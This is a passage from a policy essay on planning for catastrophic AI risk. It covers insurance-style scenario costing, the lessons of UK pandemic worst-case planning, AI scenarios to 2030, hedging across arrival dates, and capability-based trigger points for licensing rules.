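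Some harms may not break into smooth parts like these. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a simple mathematical system that does no damage until some property, such as the computing power behind it, crosses a critical value and the system jumps to a much worse state. Under certain assumptions, losses beyond the jump roughly follow a Pareto distribution. The note contains no data and assumes the jump from the start, so it shows how AI losses could have a fat tail but not whether they do. Researchers have not settled how to choose between such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list questions that the field has yet to answer.

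### Costing disasters as insurers do

The American government already asks insurers to estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme that shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks between insurers and the Treasury. Each year the Treasury writes a detailed scenario and requires all but the smallest participating insurers to estimate what it would cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI.

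The scenarios are very specific. The 2024 scenario had a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, and gave the map coordinates, wind speed and area of contamination. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and injury claims, and an outside firm combines the answers anonymously for the Treasury. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The total for one scenario, involving nuclear power plants, passed $240 billion. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

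Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can estimate a probability distribution over events that nobody has thought of. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and need only its frequency, but AI analysts often don't know which events to look for. They propose that one team write scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, with the two teams taking turns. Each round would move some events out of the unimagined group.

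They expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears as well as correct complacency, since underwriters would have to give implausible stories a low weight. They also respond to the objection that AI disasters are too strange for insurers to estimate their cost. An epidemic or a power failure does much the same damage whether or not AI caused it, so insurers could reuse estimates they already have. Terrorism is now insured, although many people thought it was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

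The largest weakness of the terrorism exercise is that it does not estimate how likely the event is, which officials need to know as well as the loss. The Treasury specifies the event, and insurers estimate the loss if it happens. In the simplest insurance model, which *Dark Speculation* uses as its starting point, expected loss is the rate of disasters multiplied by the average loss from each. A disaster that costs £100 billion and happens once in 50 years costs £2 billion a year on average, while the same disaster once in 5,000 years costs £20 million a year. *Dark Speculation* asks underwriters for the rate as well, but they would have no more of a historical record to work from than Hubinger or the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

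Insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on past incidents, according to EconoFact. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the government begin by collecting that data in a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's. It also points out that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never gained the means to check clients' security, so underwriters could charge for bad practice but not correct it. A yearly exercise might similarly give ministers good prices for AI disasters without making the disasters less likely.

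The method is also limited by scale. The Treasury's scenarios each describe a single attack in one country on one day, while an AI disaster might spread across the world and set off others. Insurers count claims, so they would miss the many victims of a global catastrophe who had no policy, and after human extinction there would be no insurers or claimants. The method therefore suits the middle of the exceedance table, the disasters that cost between $100 billion and a few trillion, where the expert panel's answers leave the widest gap. Estimates for the top of the table, which holds most of the expected deaths, would still depend on forecasters' judgement.

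## Scenarios and trigger points for officials

Experts may never agree on how likely the worst AI disasters are, and officials will have to act before anyone finds out. One approach is to give them several possible futures, called scenarios, and rules for acting, rather than a summary number. A trigger point is an observation, chosen in advance, that starts the next step of a plan.

### Raising a sea wall in stages

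Kopp and colleagues distinguish projections, which describe the future, from scenarios, which guide decisions about it. They suggest that cautious planners may need an adaptation pathway when experts can't agree on a single probability distribution and a lot is at stake. On such a pathway, planners begin with low-regret steps, which are worth taking in almost any future, and prepare further steps to take as conditions approach a threshold.

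Suppose a town's sea wall is safe until the sea has risen another 50 centimetres, and a higher wall takes 15 years to plan and build. The low-regret steps are to reserve land behind the wall and measure the sea level every year. If the sea could rise by as much as 1 centimetre a year during those 15 years, the town must start work when the rise reaches 35 centimetres. It doesn't need to know whether that will happen in 2050 or 2090, so it can agree on a plan without settling which ice-sheet model is right.

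Some of the disagreement remains, because planners still have to choose the fastest rate of rise to guard against. If the sea could rise by 2 centimetres a year, the town would have to start at 20 centimetres instead of 35. But planners have to judge that rate over only 15 years instead of a whole century, and they can revise it as measurements come in.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

British emergency planners have long planned for one bad scenario per risk, the "reasonable worst-case scenario". *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) quotes government scientists' 2010 explanation that this scenario excludes possibilities so improbable that planning for them would waste resources, and that most pandemics should turn out milder than it. The scenario therefore lies in the upper tail of a harm forecast, but its definition does not specify a percentile.

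The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) shows how easily such a scenario can confuse a minister. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The 3% was based on the three pandemics of the twentieth century, whatever their severity, so the chance of a pandemic that killed 750,000 people was lower. A minister who multiplied the two figures would overestimate expected deaths at 22,500 a year.

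The inquiry mainly criticised planners for relying on too few scenarios. The 2019 risk assessment had one for pandemic influenza, with 820,000 deaths, and one for any other new infectious disease, with 200. Planners had based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, so they had no scenario for another kind of virus spreading as widely as influenza. The inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable. It also found that because the influenza scenario left out countermeasures, planners treated the deaths as inevitable and gave little thought to stopping the spread.

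Early in 2020 SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, adapted the influenza scenario to Covid-19. According to Birch, the adapted scenario assumed that the virus would infect 80% of the population in about nine weeks and kill 1% of those infected, or about 520,000 people. SAGE's advice also assumed that no vaccine would arrive in time, that contact tracing would stop working, and that restrictions would last only 13 to 17 weeks. On these assumptions, stopping the virus in spring would only delay it until autumn, when hospitals are busier, so between 5 and 16 March SAGE advised against the strictest measures.

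That advice suited the worst case but would have been disastrous in a better future where a vaccine arrived. Birch argues that a milder pandemic can call for a different strategy, whereas for other hazards, planning for the worst often prepares a government for milder cases too. A smaller flood, for example, needs the same sandbags in smaller numbers. The scenario was also too optimistic in places. SAGE assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, although other early estimates went as high as 6.6.

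Knowing the worst case did not make the UK's governments act in time. Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* in November 2025. She said that all four governments had known that up to 80% of people might catch the virus, yet February 2020 was "a lost month". The evidence suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. Birch cites modelling in which total infections in England rose from about 24,000 on 2 March to about 2 million three weeks later. A trigger agreed in January might have saved some of the lost time, but none of the governments had planned for a lockdown.

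The inquiry recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, including some beyond the reasonable worst case. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team behind the assessments from 2016 to 2020, had objected that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many kinds of pandemic. She preferred to build general capabilities that the government could adapt quickly. Her objection is fair for most risks but weak for a pandemic, which the government ranked as its most serious civil emergency risk.

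The inquiry also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, since it is hard to estimate and unlikely disasters still happen. The 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded any risk with less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of occurring in five years. When harm is fat-tailed, such a cut-off can exclude much of the expected loss. For example, a 1-in-40,000 chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in Britain would add more than 1,600 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths would add 1,000. But ignoring likelihood altogether would leave the government with no way to divide a budget between risks.

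In its March 2026 response to the inquiry, the UK government said it had drafted a plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out which bodies would meet and how they should make decisions. That should help, but the "lost month" suggests that officials also need to agree in advance on what will trigger the process.

### AI futures to 2030

The British government and the OECD have both published scenarios for the future of AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which officials wrote in 2023, contained the first British set. The office updated it in June 2026 with the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*. The OECD's scenarios are in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026).

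| Pace of progress | British scenarios, and AI's ability by 2030 | OECD scenario, and AI's ability by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Progress Stalls: tasks that take people hours |
| Slower | Slow Burn, Open Frontier: better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Progress Slows: clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| As in recent years | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy: matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Progress Continues: many professional tasks that take people up to a month |
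| Faster | Take-Off: better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Progress Accelerates: matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

Neither set gives probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI's future is too uncertain to assign them. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as out of scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. There are other good reasons to leave them out. The British scenarios can overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing, so that departments can test policies against them. A probability for such a future might make it look inevitable, as the deaths in the influenza scenario did.

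I think arithmetic is a stronger reason than style to include probabilities, because readers who are given none will supply their own.

To choose its original five scenarios, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, cut them to 13 that made sense, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. Someone who sees the five may give each a one-in-five chance, even though the office chose them for variety.

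Scenario writers also often give little prominence to what they know about likelihood. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios, although they thought a wide range was plausible. This appears near the end of the paper, so a minister who read only the executive summary would learn just that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios.

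Without probabilities, it is also harder to see when a scenario is out of date. "Progress Stalls" describes a 2030 in which AI is about as capable as it was in late 2025, when, according to Hobbs and colleagues, it could solve 20% of the FrontierMath problems. In September 2026, seven months after the paper came out, AI reached 94%. AI could still stall, but only at a much higher level than the scenario describes.

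A compromise is to give probabilities for the pace of progress but not for the detailed scenarios. The Take-Off scenario requires AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35–65% chance of that before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply only about a 20% chance that, by 2039, experts will agree a roughly comparable system exists. Printing both figures beside the scenario would show ministers how far forecasters disagree.

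### Hedging across dates

A minister given several scenarios can still choose the most convenient one. Ord fears that ministers will do the same with dates, and argues that a wide forecast obliges them to allow for every credible date. He expects others to wait until experts are sure, but he thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events themselves arrive, when only crude, hurried measures will remain.

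Ord recommends hedging instead. He wants governments to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because they are least ready for it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field. He allows about five years for a new book to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He also warns against fitting plans too closely to today's politics, since by 2035 different companies may lead the field and unemployment may be much higher.

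Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that most people should focus on the possibility of AI arriving early. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that work aimed at early arrival achieves more, because the world will have changed less and the danger will be greater. He thought such work usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival helps less if AI comes early. He was most sympathetic to the objection that efforts to improve the long-run future, beyond preventing disaster, might achieve more if AI takes longer.

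The choice between projects depends heavily on how useful each remains if AI arrives earlier or later than it was designed for. In the hypothetical forecast with a median of 8 years, AI has a 32% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives by then, and another helps only if it arrives later. The early project is the better choice only if it does at least 2.1 times as much good when AI comes early as the other does when AI comes late. If the early project also provides half of the other's value when AI comes late, that threshold falls to about 1.1 times.

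The two positions are closer when applied to governments. Ord also wants governments to do more about early arrival, and a ministry can run projects for both early and late arrival, while a single researcher usually has to choose. But a ministry that spent nearly all its resources on the next five years would train too few of the inspectors it might need later. The hypothetical forecast gives about a one-in-four chance that AI takes more than 16 years to arrive.

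### Setting a trigger for AI

Trigger points let officials wait without making Ord's second error, as long as the signal comes early enough. Getting an early signal is harder with AI than with sea levels. The Government Office for Science cites METR's time horizon for software tasks, which at a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months.

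Suppose a government wants licensing rules in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours. The table gives the task length at which officials would need to start work on the rules.

| Task length doubles every | Rules take two years to prepare | Rules take six months to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 hours | 500 hours |
| 6 months | 125 hours | 1,000 hours |

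At the recent pace, a government that needs two years should have started before February 2026. The AI trigger is also very sensitive to the assumed pace. Doubling the rate of sea-level rise lowered the town's trigger from 35 centimetres to 20, but halving the doubling time lowers the AI trigger from 125 hours to 8.

Officials therefore gain a lot by shortening the time they need to prepare. If Parliament passes the powers now and ministers only have to activate them, the rules might take six months instead of two years. The low-regret steps for AI are probably standby powers, trained staff and a duty on companies to report test results.

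A trigger also has to be hard to evade. Companies may keep their best models private or train them to do well on a published test, so officials would need several measures and access to unreleased systems. A later minister could move an inconvenient trigger, though this would be harder if Parliament wrote it into law.

### One forecast in five forms

Suppose a British minister receives the hypothetical forecast at the start of 2027, and general elections take place in mid-2029 and every five years after. An adviser could present the forecast in five ways.

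| Form | What the minister reads | What it keeps | What it loses | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | An even chance by the end of 2034 | The median | The width, the skew and both tails | Choosing a date when being early and being late do equal harm |
| 80% interval | An 80% chance between 2029 and 2055, with 10% on each side | The width | Which years inside the range are likelier | Checking whether a long-term plan would survive either extreme |
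| Fixed dates | 8% by the end of 2028, 24% by 2030, 55% by 2035, 71% by 2040, 86% by 2050 | Most of the curve, including the skew | Who should act, and how | Deciding when a law must be in force |
| Terms of office | 12% in this parliament, 35% in the next, 20% in the one after, 33% later | Which government would face the event | Timing within each term, and the shape of the late tail | Dividing work between this government and its successors |
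| Three scenarios with trigger points | About a quarter by 2030, a half from 2031 to 2042, a quarter later, each with a signal and a response | Rough probabilities and a plan | Detail within each period | Running a programme in stages |

If being late is much worse than being early, the single year should be earlier than 2034, perhaps early 2029, the 10th percentile. The interval should be shown with the median, or readers may take the midpoint, 2042, as the most likely date.

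The fixed dates are the easiest to match to a decision. There is an 8% chance that advanced AI arrives before standby powers that take two years to put in place, and a 32% chance that it arrives before a law that takes five. If a bill begun now came into force only at the end of the next parliament, the chance would be 47%.

The fifth form needs a second table, with signals and responses that the minister has agreed in advance.

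| Scenario | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Early, by the end of 2030 | Independent evaluators find that AI has doubled the pace of research at a leading company | Ministers activate licensing powers that Parliament has already passed |
| Middle, 2031 to 2042 | AI reliably does a month of professional work unaided, but research has not sped up that much | Parliament debates a permanent law, and departments expand training |
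| Late, after 2042 | The evaluators' main measures hardly rise for two years | Ministers review the standby powers and move money to long-term research |

These signals are illustrations, and real ones would need frequent revision. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up, which suggests that a trigger set at a twofold speed-up might already be close.

Signals can also mislead. Suppose the first one would appear in time in 80% of the cases where AI arrives by the end of 2030, and in 20% of the other cases. The chance of arrival by then would rise from 24% to about 56% if the signal appeared, and fall to about 7% if it did not. A minister who acted on the signal would have about a 44% chance of acting too soon, so the first response should be easy to undo, such as a licensing requirement that lapses after two years unless Parliament renews it.
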